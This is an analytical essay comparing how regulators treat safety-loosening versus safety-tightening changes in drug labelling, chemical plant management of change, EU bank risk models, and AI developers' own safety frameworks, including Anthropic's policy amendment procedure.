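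Merck later received reports of fractures in patients taking Fosamax, including one from a doctor whose hospital staff had begun to speak of the "Fosamax Fracture". In 2008 it asked the FDA for prior approval to change two parts of the label. The agency agreed to list the fractures as an adverse reaction. It rejected a longer passage under precautions that described "stress fractures", which it did not think were clearly related to the fractures in the published reports. The FDA invited Merck to correct the application and resubmit it, but Merck withdrew it and added the adverse reaction through the immediate route. In 2011 the FDA ordered a full warning. When Merck again proposed "stress fractures", the agency explained that most doctors would take the phrase to mean a minor injury.

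More than 500 patients who had broken a thigh bone between 1999 and 2010 sued Merck, which argued that the FDA's 2008 refusal proved the agency would have rejected any warning. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back to the lower court and defined "clear evidence" as evidence that the manufacturer fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the manufacturer it would not approve it. A judge, not a jury, decides whether that happened.

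A regulator's silence does not count as a refusal, and neither does its rejection of a badly worded request. A company that believes a warning is unjustified but wants protection in court has to present the full case for the warning to the FDA and have it rejected. The Fosamax record also shows that it can be hard to tell whether a label change would increase or reduce safety. Merck wanted to add text about a danger, which seems to make a label safer, but the FDA objected that the wording made a serious injury sound trivial. A misleadingly mild warning can be worse than none if doctors conclude from it that someone has already investigated the danger.

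### How long warnings take

A 2013 study by Lester and colleagues examined the safety changes made to drug labels in 2010 and found that the median change came 11 years after the drug's approval. The median was 10 years for boxed warnings and 13 for contraindications, and these most serious changes came between 2 and 63 years after approval. The FDA cited the study in its proposal for generic manufacturers.

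These figures do not show how much time the immediate route saves, because they are not broken down by route. They also count from the drug's approval, when the danger may have been unknown, rather than from the first good evidence of it. Some of the 11 years is the time it takes for enough patients to use a drug, which no change rule can shorten.

The dates are clearer in the two court cases, and in both the manufacturer could have acted sooner. Wyeth learned of the first amputation in 1967 and worked with the FDA on the label then, but in the 33 years before Levine's injury it never used the immediate route to warn specifically about IV push. Merck conceded that it could have tried to add its warning through that route before 2010. In both cases, most of the delay came before a reviewer received a supplement on the right subject. Two lawsuits are a biased sample, since patients sue over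 warnings that came late. Still, a fast route for tightening a label helps only after the manufacturer decides to tighten it, and these companies had commercial reasons not to.

### Varenicline's boxed warning

Varenicline, which Pfizer sold in America as Chantix, helps people quit smoking by reducing the craving for nicotine. The FDA approved it in 2006. Reports soon followed of users who had become hostile, depressed or suicidal, and in July 2009 the agency required a boxed warning on varenicline and on bupropion, another drug used to quit smoking. The evidence was mostly case reports, which have no comparison group and so could not separate the drug's effects from other causes. Quitting nicotine can itself cause irritability and low mood, and smokers already have higher rates of psychiatric illness than other people.

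The FDA also required the manufacturers to run a trial, known as EAGLES. Anthenelli and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in 2016. They randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half had a current or past psychiatric disorder, and the researchers analysed that group separately. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with another 12 weeks of follow-up. Everyone received both pills and patches, real or dummy, so that neither participants nor staff knew which treatment was real. The main outcome was the share who had at least one moderate or severe psychiatric event from a list that included agitation, hostility, depression, psychosis and suicidal behaviour. The safety analysis covered 8,058 people.

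| Participants | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric disorder | 1.3% (13 of 990) | 2.2% (22 of 989) | 2.5% (25 of 1,006) | 2.4% (24 of 999) |
| Psychiatric disorder | 6.5% (67 of 1,026) | 6.7% (68 of 1,017) | 5.2% (53 of 1,016) | 4.9% (50 of 1,015) |

Among people without a psychiatric disorder, those on varenicline had fewer events than those on placebo. Among people with one, the event rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on varenicline, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher, so chance could explain the difference. The trial gave good evidence against a large effect in either group, but it could not rule out a moderate effect in the psychiatric group.

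Trials of this size cannot settle the question for the rarest harms. For two groups of *n* people each, in which a share *p* have the event, the confidence interval for the difference extends on either side by about

1.96 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,000 people in each group and an event that happens to 5 per cent of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between groups extends 1.9 percentage points on either side, close to the interval in the EAGLES trial. If a drug doubled the risk of an event from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, researchers would need about 11,500 people in each group to narrow the interval to one in 1,000 on either side. Suicide is rarer still, and the only EAGLES participant who died by suicide was taking the placebo.

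In September 2016 the FDA consulted a joint meeting of two of its advisory committees about the boxed warning. Ten members voted to remove it, four to reword it and five to keep it. The FDA removed it that December, but kept an ordinary warning about psychiatric effects lower down in the label. The FDA had added the box a little over three years after approving the drug, and took more than seven years to remove it, mostly because the trial took so long to set up, run and analyse.

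The 2009 warning met the FDA's own standard, because several years of similar reports are reasonable evidence even if the suspicion later turns out to be mostly unfounded. But it had a downside. In EAGLES, 21.8 per cent of the people on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, against 9.4 per cent on placebo. If a boxed warning deterred 100,000 smokers from taking the drug, and they tried to quit without any other treatment, about 12,400 fewer of them would have succeeded over that period. Some would have quit later or used a patch, so the real loss per deterred smoker was probably smaller, but continued smoking kills people. In the quarry calculation, a needless safeguard loses a little money until someone reverses it. A warning that deters patients from taking an effective drug can have an expected loss large enough to justify some review beforehand, or at least a firm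 date for a review afterwards.

Section 314.70 sets no such date. A warning stays until somebody assembles the evidence to remove it, and the rule doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so. Varenicline's manufacturer had a valuable product to defend and an FDA order to run the trial. An old generic drug with a doubtful warning has neither a manufacturer with that incentive nor an FDA order, and no company is likely to pay for a study of 8,000 people when its competitors would share the benefit.

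### The menopausal hormone warnings

In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would have most of the boxed warnings removed from hormone products for menopause. The FDA had added the warnings in 2003, after a large American trial, the Women's Health Initiative, stopped one of its comparisons early. Women taking oestrogen with a progestin had more breast cancer, heart disease, strokes and blood clots than women on placebo. The increases were small in absolute terms, about eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women, and the participants were 63 on average, about a decade older than most women who start treatment. The FDA still applied the warning to the whole class, including low-dose vaginal products that release very little hormone into the blood.

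The agency asked manufacturers to remove the statements on cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning. It kept a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on products that deliver oestrogen alone to the whole body. It relied on a review of published research, public comments and a panel of invited experts that met in July 2025.

Much of the criticism was about that panel. The FDA had chosen the members for the occasion, and most of them already favoured removal. The agency did not consult one of its standing advisory committees, which meet under formal conflict-of-interest rules and usually vote in public. The objection is weaker for the vaginal products, because the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had been asking for that change for years. It is stronger for pills and patches that act on the whole body, because their benefits and risks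 depend on a woman's age and on which hormones she takes, and a recorded vote would have shown how far the experts disagreed.

The FDA acted on varenicline after a new trial designed to assess the risk and a divided public vote. For the hormone products, it reinterpreted evidence that was mostly years old. That can be a good reason to remove a warning, especially one that was too broad from the start. But the FDA itself proposed loosening the hormone warnings, so requiring its prior approval provided no independent check. Only the advisory committees could provide one, and the FDA can decide not to consult them.

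## Management of change in chemical plants

An American chemical company that wants to alter its plant usually reviews and approves the change itself, without notifying a regulator. The US rule treats changes that tighten safety the same way as changes that loosen it.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required management of change since 1992 for processes that hold large quantities of toxic, reactive or flammable chemicals. Paragraph (l) of OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) covers any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, and any change to a facility that affects such a process. The only exception is "replacement in kind", so a company that adds a second shutdown valve must follow the same procedure as one that removes its only shutdown valve.

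### What the company must settle first

Before any change, the company's written procedures must make sure that someone has addressed five points:

- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any alterations to the operating procedures;
- the period for which the change is needed;
- who has to authorise it.

Before the altered part starts up, the company must then inform and train the people who operate the process, and any maintenance workers and contractors whose tasks the change affects. If the change makes the plant's written information out of date, the company must correct it. This baseline information includes piping diagrams, safe limits for temperature and pressure, and the design of the pressure relief system. A modification large enough to alter this information also needs a separate safety review before start-up.

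OSHA lets the company decide who approves a change and does not require it to stop one that would reduce safety. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, noted this gap in *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016). The regulations require a company to consider a change's effect on safety, while industry guidance also calls for it to find and control any new hazard. Outside checks are limited as well. The company must audit its own compliance every three years, using at least one person who knows the process.

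Every five years, a team that includes engineers and someone with experience of the process must update its hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong. This protects against drift because the team must make the analysis match the current plant, including all the small changes that have built up. The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, requires no equivalent review of risk increases that operators judged to be minimal one at a time.

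### Replacement in kind

OSHA defines a replacement in kind as one "which satisfies the design specification". Such replacements are exempt from review, so whether a job is reviewed depends on how much the specification contains. If a specification gives a valve's size and pressure rating but omits the material of its seal, a fitter could install a valve with a rubber seal that the chemical slowly dissolves, and the job would count as replacement in kind. If the specification had named the material, the same valve would have needed a review. This is one reason to keep written information complete and accurate, which OSHA describes in its guidance as essential to the whole programme.

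### Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in England, passed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through a series of reactors. On 27 March 1974 staff found a leaking crack in reactor 5. The company shut the plant, removed the reactor, and joined reactors 4 and 6 with a temporary 20-inch pipe so production could continue. On 1 June the pipe ruptured and the escaping vapour exploded. According to the British Health and Safety Executive's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, the explosion killed 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 others on the site. Another 53 people outside the site reported injuries. The main office block was empty because it was a Saturday.

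Nypro had made no drawing of the pipe and had not pressure-tested it after installation. HSE says the company did only limited calculations, and none for the pipe's dog-legged shape or for the bellows, the flexible joints at its ends. *Safety under scrutiny*, by Jenson, Lawford and colleagues, says it did no calculations at all, and that an acting chief mechanical engineer who was not qualified for the post signed off the work. The pipe also rested on scaffolding, and nobody had considered how far it might move, according to a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2004).

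Investigators still argue about what set off the rupture. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the official inquiry thought the modification had most probably destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant. Ralph King, an industrial chemist, later suggested that water had mixed with the hot cyclohexane, boiled and caused a sudden rise in pressure, and tests that HSE commissioned in 2000 confirmed that this can happen. HSE also mentions a possible earlier fire on a smaller pipe nearby. Either event could have put an extra load on the temporary pipe, but neither explains why the company ran the plant with a pipe it had never tested.

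A test of whether safety would be reduced would have been hard to apply to this change. Removing a cracked, leaking reactor was plainly a precaution, but the pipe that bridged the gap was dangerous. The change probably also looked less important because it was temporary. The lesson in the AIChE bulletin is that temporary changes need as rigorous a review as permanent ones.

### The valves at Geismar

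At the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, a column separated propylene from propane. Two heat exchangers called reboilers heated the column. In each reboiler, hot water ran through thin tubes and boiled the propane around them inside a steel shell. A relief valve on top of the column opened if the pressure rose too high. It also protected the reboilers, because nothing blocked the path between them and the column.

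Residue from the water gradually clogged the tubes, and cleaning them meant stopping the column. In 2000 managers approved $270,000 for valves on six of the plant's heat exchangers, so that one reboiler could be closed off for cleaning while the other ran. Workers installed them in early 2001. Closing the new valves also cut off the idle reboiler from the relief valve.

Williams began its management of change review on 2 March 2001, after the unit had restarted. Managers from six departments answered a checklist with "yes", "no" or "n/a". They recorded that nobody needed to lock the valves open, that the existing operating procedures were adequate and that the change did not require a full hazard analysis. The only applicable start-up procedure was generic, last revised in 1996, and assumed that the propane ran inside the tubes and the hot water outside. Anyone who followed it on these reboilers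 could have heated a closed vessel. The CSB found that the reviewers had concentrated on the paperwork and maintenance for the new valves and had not considered how the valves affected the rest of the process.

On 13 June 2013 the flow of hot water through the working reboiler dropped. A supervisor went to find out why, and the CSB thinks he probably opened the water valves on the other reboiler, which had been idle for 16 months, while its propane valves were still shut. Liquid propane heated up and expanded inside the closed shell. About three minutes later the shell burst, at a pressure the CSB estimated at between 674 and 1,212 pounds per square inch, and the propane caught fire. The supervisor and an operator died, and 167 people reported injuries, 164 of them contractors. Fines for the OSHA violations totaled $36,000, less than a seventh of what Williams had budgeted for the valves.

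In 2001, Williams added equipment that gave operators more control and left the relief valve in place with the same setting. On paper, the company had not removed or weakened any safeguard. A reviewer would have had to trace the route from the reboiler to the relief valve to see that the change reduced safety. A rule that required approval only for changes that reduce safety might not have triggered a review. OSHA's rule did require one, but Williams conducted it late and missed the hazard.

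### A safety measure that hid the danger

Five years later, in 2006, a team updating the hazard analysis noticed that the reboilers might lack pressure relief. It recommended locking open at least one valve on each with a car seal, a device that stops people from moving a valve without authority. Workers sealed the valve on the reboiler then in use. The valve on the idle reboiler, which needed the protection more, stayed closed and unsealed. In January 2010 Williams marked the recommendation "Complete".

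Burridge (2016), in *CSB Cites Poor Safety for Williams Explosion*, reports that the board counted the valves and these controls on their position among the changes that brought new hazards to the reboiler. That slightly overstates the controls' role if it refers to the physical danger, which dated from 2001. The seal did harm by making the record wrong. When an outside engineer warned in 2008 that the reboilers had no adequate relief, Williams decided that the planned seals would solve the problem. The 2011 hazard analysis team relied on the record and listed seals on both reboilers as existing safeguards without going to look.

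Sealing both reboilers open, as the 2006 team intended, would have kept the idle one full of flammable liquid, adding to the amount that could escape in an accident. The CSB thought this unnecessary and preferred a relief valve on each reboiler, which needs no human action and is harder to install incorrectly. At Flixborough, too, one safeguard interfered with another. The plant was short of the nitrogen it used to keep air out of the process, and HSE says this would have tended to discourage operators from venting gas to reduce the pressure. The nuclear criteria on new kinds of accident are partly meant to identify such side effects.

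Williams never put the seal through a management of change review. The CSB thought this was probably because key operations staff did not realise it needed one. People may well judge for themselves whether a change reduces safety, and assume that an improvement is exempt even where the rule does not exempt it.

The earlier quarry figures suggest why reviewing changes in both directions can still make sense. The inspector's check of a proposal to lower the speed limit saved $50 on average and cost $1,500. Suppose a foreman could check it for $20 but would catch only a quarter of mistakes instead of half. His check would save $25, slightly more than it cost. For a proposal to raise the limit, the foreman's check would save $2,500 and the inspector's $5,000, so the inspector would still be the better choice even after paying for his time. A cheap internal check therefore suits every change,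 and a costly external one suits the dangerous changes, but OSHA's rule requires only the internal check.

### Permits to bypass a safeguard

Whether a change reduces or increases safety matters more in the daily running of a plant than in the regulation. Sensors fail and alarms go off for no reason, so operators sometimes need to disable an alarm or an automatic shutdown while the plant keeps running. Sites commonly require a written permit for this, on top of any management of change review, but no permit is needed to switch the alarm back on.

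If a storage tank's high-level alarm keeps sounding falsely, the permit to disable it would name the alarm, give the reason, and set out a substitute, such as an operator reading the level gauge every 15 minutes. It would also give an expiry time, perhaps the end of the shift, after which someone more senior would have to approve an extension. The details vary from site to site because OSHA's standard has no separate provision on bypasses. The standard requires the company to decide how long a change is needed but sets no maximum. Its closest provision is the permit for welding and other hot work near a covered process, which must state the authorised dates and the object being worked on.

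With an expiry time, a bypass ends unless someone justifies keeping it, which reverses the default that applies to drug warnings. This helps most when people would otherwise forget that a safeguard is off. The idle reboiler at Geismar was in effect on bypass for 16 months, and no permit required anyone to review it. A monthly renewal might have prompted somebody to ask what protected the vessel, though a busy supervisor could also have signed every renewal without checking.

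### Larger modifications in Europe

The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 covers sites where a major chemical accident could happen. Before an operator makes a modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, it must review its safety documents, update them where necessary and give the regulator the details. Britain kept the same arrangement after leaving the EU.

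This is weaker than prior approval, because the operator only has to inform the authority. But the authority must prohibit the use of a plant whose precautions are seriously deficient, so it can stop a bad modification if it reads the details in time. The duty to inform depends on how large the consequences could be, whether the operator expects the risk to rise or fall. A separate EU law on industrial pollution comes closer to requiring approval only for changes that reduce safety. It requires a permit before any substantial change, meaning one that may significantly harm health or the environment.

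The European approach might have required Williams to describe its valves to an outsider before fitting them, but only if the company had recognised that the valves could have significant consequences. Its own reviewers thought the valves did not even justify a hazard analysis.

### How often poor control of changes leads to accidents

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, wrote in 2008 that "insufficient control of changes plays a major role in accidents" (quoted by the CSB). It based this on experience and gave no figure. Flixborough and Geismar are weak evidence of how often poorly controlled changes lead to accidents, since people study them because they ended in deaths.

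A trustworthy figure would be hard to produce. The CSB traced Geismar to the 2001 valves, the half-finished seal and the lack of a procedure for that day's work, so a statistician could file it under management of change, hazard analysis or operating procedures. Accidents can also happen years after the mistakes that cause them. The plant ran for 12 years with the hazard in place, and until the accident it would have looked like evidence that the review had worked. Accident reports don't show how many badly reviewed changes did no harm.

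### The US rules in 2025 and 2026

OSHA has been considering revising its standard since August 2013, when President Obama ordered the agency to look for ways to modernise it, seven weeks after the Geismar explosion. OSHA asked the public for information that December, convened a panel on small businesses in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022, according to its *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*. In September 2025 it moved the revision to its list of "long-term actions", according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025). The revision is still on that list in the 2026 agenda, according to a summary by the law firm Orr & Reno, so OSHA expects to take no new step on it within 12 months.

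The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel programme for preventing chemical accidents, with the same requirements on management of change. The Obama administration added other duties to the programme in 2017, the first Trump administration removed most of them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and extended them in 2024. Companies were to comply with many of the 2024 duties, including audits by outsiders and investigations into the root causes of accidents, by 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

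In February 2026 the EPA proposed to undo much of this. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* describes two options for the outside audits. The agency would either drop them or require them only at sites with two or more reportable accidents in five years, and that requirement would lapse after ten years. It would also scale back workers' authority to stop unsafe work. The main changes in that summary would not alter the management of change duty, but they would reduce the number of people outside management who could notice a company neglecting it. Mondaq reported that the EPA expected to publish a final rule in late 2026.

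EPA (2026) says that the proposal would remove burdens where "there is not specific data available to show" that the present standards reduce accidents. This requires supporters of a safeguard to prove that it works, instead of requiring whoever wants to drop it to show that it is unnecessary. Such proof is hard to provide for these duties because companies have had little chance to generate the data. The first Trump administration rescinded most of the 2017 versions before they took effect, and the main 2024 duties are not due until 2027. The agency's better argument is that reportable accidents fell by about 45 per cent under the older requirements, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. This shows that accidents can decline without the new duties, but not how many of the remaining 81 an outside auditor might have prevented.

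## Bank risk models that lower capital requirements

A bank comes closer than a chemical plant to having a single figure for its safety. Regulators require banks to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The amount depends on a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans after each is multiplied by a risk weight, which is higher for riskier loans. A bank can take the weights from standard rules or, with its supervisor's permission, estimate the risks with its own statistical models. The models predict how likely a borrower is to default and what share of the loan the bank would then lose, and a formula in EU law turns these estimates into a risk weight.

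Suppose a bank has €200 billion of mortgages with an average risk weight of 20 per cent, which makes €40 billion of risk-weighted assets, and must hold 12 per cent of that, or €4.8 billion, as capital. A new model predicts that the bank will lose 17.5 cents on each euro of defaulted mortgages instead of 20. The formula makes the risk weight proportional to this estimate, so the bank's risk-weighted assets fall to €35 billion and its required capital to €4.2 billion. The bank has made no new loans and its borrowers are no safer, but it may now pay €600 million to its shareholders or lend against it. As with a nuclear plant's methods of evaluation, the new estimate could be right, in which case the old requirement was higher than necessary, but the bank benefits from a lower estimate even if it is wrong.

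### The EU thresholds

The main EU rule on these changes is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014). A bank needs prior approval for a change to a credit risk model that cuts either

- the whole group's risk-weighted assets by 1.5 per cent or more, or
- the risk-weighted assets covered by that model by 15 per cent or more.

If the cut is below both approval thresholds but at least 5 per cent of the assets the model covers, the bank must notify its supervisor two months before using the new model. During that time, the supervisor can object that the change needs approval. A bank may report other changes afterwards, at least once a year.

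Suppose the bank in the example has €300 billion of risk-weighted assets, including the €40 billion of mortgages and €5 billion of credit card debt. The table shows the route several possible changes would take under the thresholds.

| Change (€ billion) | Effect on the portfolio | Effect on the total | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, 40 to 35 | −12.5% | −1.67% | Prior approval |
| Mortgages, 40 to 37 | −7.5% | −1.0% | Two months' notice |
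| Mortgages, 40 to 39 | −2.5% | −0.33% | Report afterwards |
| Mortgages, 40 to 45 | +12.5% | +1.67% | Report afterwards |
| Credit cards, 5 to 4.2 | −16% | −0.27% | Prior approval |

The cut in the mortgage figure to €35 billion exceeds the threshold for the total but not the one for the portfolio. The credit card change does the opposite. An increase of any size reaches neither threshold. For any bank, the 1.5 per cent threshold is stricter for portfolios that make up more than a tenth of the total, and the 15 per cent threshold is stricter for smaller ones.

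The total includes only credit risk and dilution risk, which is the risk that an invoice the bank has bought loses value because, for example, the customer returned the goods. It omits risk-weighted assets for trading losses and for fraud or failed systems. If the bank had another €60 billion of those and could include them, the mortgage cut would be 1.39 per cent of the total and would not need approval.

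The bank must also compare the two models on the same loans at the same date. Otherwise, new lending could hide a reduction. If the bank's mortgages grew by a tenth during the year, the old model would give €44 billion and the new one €38.5 billion, a fall of 12.5 per cent. Compared with last year's €40 billion, the fall would appear to be less than 4 per cent, and the bank could report the change afterwards instead of seeking prior approval.

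The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the EU's technical standards for banks, proposed a revision in March 2026. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would keep all three percentages. The draft needs the Commission's endorsement, and the EU's legal database still listed the 2014 version as in force in July 2026. A separate regulation has covered the newer models for trading risk since 3 November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025).

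### Changes that need approval in either direction

The thresholds apply only to changes that lower capital requirements, but the 2014 regulation also requires approval for some kinds of change whatever their effect on capital. These include any change to the definition of default, a change to the fundamental method for estimating defaults or losses, and a change to validation (the bank's own testing of its models) that affects how accurate the bank considers the models to be. A bank also needs approval to significantly change how a model ranks borrowers, although the bank itself decides what counts as significant.

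The increase to €45 billion might therefore need approval after all. If the bank found that its mortgage model was too optimistic and replaced the basic method, it would have to wait for permission to hold more capital under the new model, even if its supervisor had demanded the correction. The EBA declined to make an exception for such cases in its draft.

Although the percentage thresholds look one-sided, these two-way criteria account for most approvals. The EBA calculated that about 70 per cent of the changes that needed approval over the previous three years would not have needed it under the thresholds alone. That figure may be unusually high, because the period overlapped with an EU programme to repair banks' models, which involved many fundamental changes.

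Requiring approval caused delays. Banks told the EBA that approval had sometimes taken several years. They have an interest in saying so, but the EBA agreed that the number of applications had strained supervisors and delayed the correction of known faults. It also said that the applications left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had found themselves.

The draft would require approval for fewer kinds of change. A bank would still need it for a fundamental redesign, such as replacing a simple regression with a neural network. Many other changes on the old list would need only two months' notice unless they crossed a threshold. The EBA kept some criteria that apply whether a change raises or lowers capital requirements, because a fundamental change can leave today's capital figure unchanged and have an effect only at another stage of the business cycle. For example, a new mortgage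 model that reacts more strongly to unemployment might give the same €40 billion as the old one this year but €32 billion in a boom.

The EBA also considered requiring approval only for changes that were both of a listed kind and above a threshold. It rejected this option because a large fall in risk-weighted assets should generally get a supervisor's attention, whatever the cause.

Under the draft, a bank that drops a validation test of its models, or lowers the pass mark, would have to give notice beforehand, while a bank that makes its tests stricter could report the change afterwards. Banks had asked for this, arguing that the burden of giving notice discouraged them from improving their checks. But they also pointed out that a new test often replaces an old one and is stricter on some models and more lenient on others. In response, the EBA would require prior notice only where the change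 is "unequivocally" more lenient, so a bank could report a mixed change afterwards. This seems inconsistent with the general rule, which the draft retains, that a bank in doubt must choose the strictest category that might apply.

The draft would also require approval for some changes because of their size, whether they raise or lower capital requirements. A bank would need approval to extend an existing model to new loans if those loans add 15 per cent or more to the risk-weighted assets the model covers. The concern is that a model built on one group of borrowers may predict badly for another, which would do more damage if the extension is large.

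### Splitting and combining changes

A bank could try to avoid the thresholds by dividing a change into pieces. The bank in the example might lower its estimate of mortgage losses in five steps, each removing about €1 billion of risk-weighted assets. Each step would be less than 5 per cent of the portfolio and about a third of 1 per cent of the total, so the bank could report all five afterwards. The 2014 regulation forbids splitting one material change into several of lower materiality, but it doesn't explain how to tell a split change from several separate ones.

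The EBA's draft fills that gap. A bank would have to count modifications as one change if it makes them to the same model at the same time, or if they are of the same nature, even when it makes them at different times. For instance, a bank that revised how it estimates recoveries from collateral, first for houses and later for offices, would add the two effects together before comparing them with the thresholds.

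Banks objected that they would have to finish every part of a long project before introducing any of it. The EBA therefore added an exception for changes that take more than a year. A bank could split such a change under a phased plan, notify its supervisor of the plan, and measure each phase separately. This weakens the ban on splitting changes for the large projects where splitting would matter most, though the supervisor would see the whole plan.

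Counting simultaneous modifications together can also help a bank avoid approval. Suppose one modification cuts the mortgage figure by €5 billion and a simultaneous one raises it by €2 billion. The first alone would need approval. Together they cut the figure by €3 billion, which is 7.5 per cent of the portfolio and 1 per cent of the total, so two months' notice would be enough unless either was of a listed kind. American nuclear operators may not offset a loosening change with an unrelated one. The draft would require the bank to give its supervisor a breakdown of the separate effects, so the supervisor could at least see the offset.

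When one change affects several models, the draft would have the bank measure the effect on each model separately. Suppose a bank changes how it treats guarantees, which cuts €4 billion from each of three portfolios of €40 billion, €50 billion and €100 billion. Each cut is 1.33 per cent of the total and at most 10 per cent of its portfolio, so none would reach a threshold for approval. Together they remove €12 billion, or 4 per cent of the total. The EBA considered adding such effects together but chose to count them separately, mainly to spare banks work and complexity.

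The thresholds also do not limit a series of unrelated changes. Five different improvements over five years, each cutting the mortgage figure by 4 per cent, would bring it from €40 billion to about €32.6 billion, a fall of more than 18 per cent. If none was of a listed kind, the bank could report each one afterwards. The main protection against this gradual reduction is a separate rule in the latest international standards, the output floor, which limits how far a bank's modelled total can fall below the total under the standard rules. The EBA cited such floors as a reason to require supervisors' approval for fewer changes.

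### What supervisors found in the models

In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began reviewing whether their risk models met the rules and gave comparable results. Its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30 per cent of them of high severity, according to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). The ECB concluded that the banks could keep using their models, but it restricted many of them.

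The ECB estimated that these restrictions, together with model changes it approved during the review, would add about €275 billion, or 12 per cent, to the risk-weighted assets covered by the models. The ratio of best-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points for the average bank and 0.51 for the median bank.

Estimates of losses after default, the figure that changed in the mortgage example, were especially weak. Among models for households and small businesses, 95 per cent of the investigations that examined these estimates produced at least one high-severity finding about them, compared with 67 per cent for estimates of how often borrowers default. For models of large companies and other banks, a bank has little data of its own because so few of these borrowers default, and some banks had based their loss estimates on unrepresentative data.

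The ECB told the press that the capital ratios had fallen because the banks held more risk than they had previously estimated (ECB 2021). The evidence for this is good but less precise than the 12 per cent figure suggests. The ECB acted immediately, for example by restricting the model, whenever a breach of the rules had led a bank to underestimate its capital requirement. A mistake that made a bank hold too much capital would not have called for the same response. The total therefore shows that many models were too optimistic, but it does not show that the average model was wrong by 12 per cent. Some findings also arose because the rules had been unclear or national authorities had interpreted them differently.

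A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use any of these models, so prior approval had not prevented the faults, partly because the requirements had changed since the first approvals. The review also found that the handling of model changes was one of the main weak points in how banks managed their models. It did not establish whether banks had misjudged their changes deliberately, and a bank that prefers lower figures could easily miss an error in its own favour without being dishonest.

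### A faster route with the capital held back

In 2025 the ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of models, and more than 90 per cent of them followed requests from banks for a first approval or a material change. ECB (2026) announced in March that it would stop investigating every material change before the bank could use it. Under the new process, due to begin on 1 October 2026, a bank may use a changed model shortly after submitting a complete application, provided that its internal control function credibly confirms that the model meets the rules. The ECB can still insist on an investigation first in sensitive cases.

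If the new model gives lower risk weights, the ECB applies a floor at 98 per cent of the current weights until it has investigated on site. In the example, the bank could start using its new mortgage model at once, but its risk-weighted assets would fall only from €40 billion to €39.2 billion, freeing €96 million of capital instead of €600 million. When a bank extends a model to new loans, the floor is 100 per cent, so it gets no capital relief before the investigation.

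This separates the use of a better model from the reward for a lower estimate, which prior approval had tied together. A bank that finds its old model too optimistic would no longer have to run it alongside the new one while it waits, because a floor does not stop capital requirements from rising. If a new model turned out to be too optimistic, the bank would have reduced its cushion by at most 2 per cent of the requirement for those loans. That limit depends on how the ECB treats a second change made before it has investigated the first. If the second floor started from the already reduced weights, two changes would allow a cut of almost 4 per cent, and further changes would allow more.

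The new route relies heavily on banks' internal checks, which needed strengthening according to the 2021 review. The ECB says its review and the EBA's repair programme have since substantially improved them. But the ECB was assessing its own work, at a time when it wanted to free its investigators for other tasks. The floor is valuable because it limits the damage if that assessment is wrong.

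## How AI developers change their own safety rules

A bank needs its supervisor's permission before a new risk model can cut its capital requirement substantially, but the companies that build the most advanced AI systems mostly decide for themselves when to change their safety rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply if it does. These frameworks serve as the baseline, but no regulator approved them, and each company can rewrite its own.

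### Anthropic's amendment procedure

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog. The procedure is the same whether a change adds a safeguard or removes one. Changes need prior approval only from people who run or oversee the company, and the public may not learn that a rule has been loosened until the day the change takes effect.

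Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the outside experts who review the company's risk reports, and for any report that justifies going ahead largely because rivals' systems are already dangerous. But the board only has to consult the Trust before it changes the policy itself, including the parts that give the Trust those approval powers. The Trust's say over who sits on the board is probably the stronger check.

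Whether a change loosens or tightens safety matters more for the safeguards in daily use. Anthropic publishes a risk report describing these safeguards every three to six months. It must keep to that description or report any noteworthy departure, generally in the next report, and it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Like the nuclear rule on minimal increases, this test applies only to changes that raise risk past a threshold. However, a nuclear operator must ask the NRC before making a larger increase, whereas Anthropic's policy has no outside reviewer to ask, and readers may learn of the change up to six months later.

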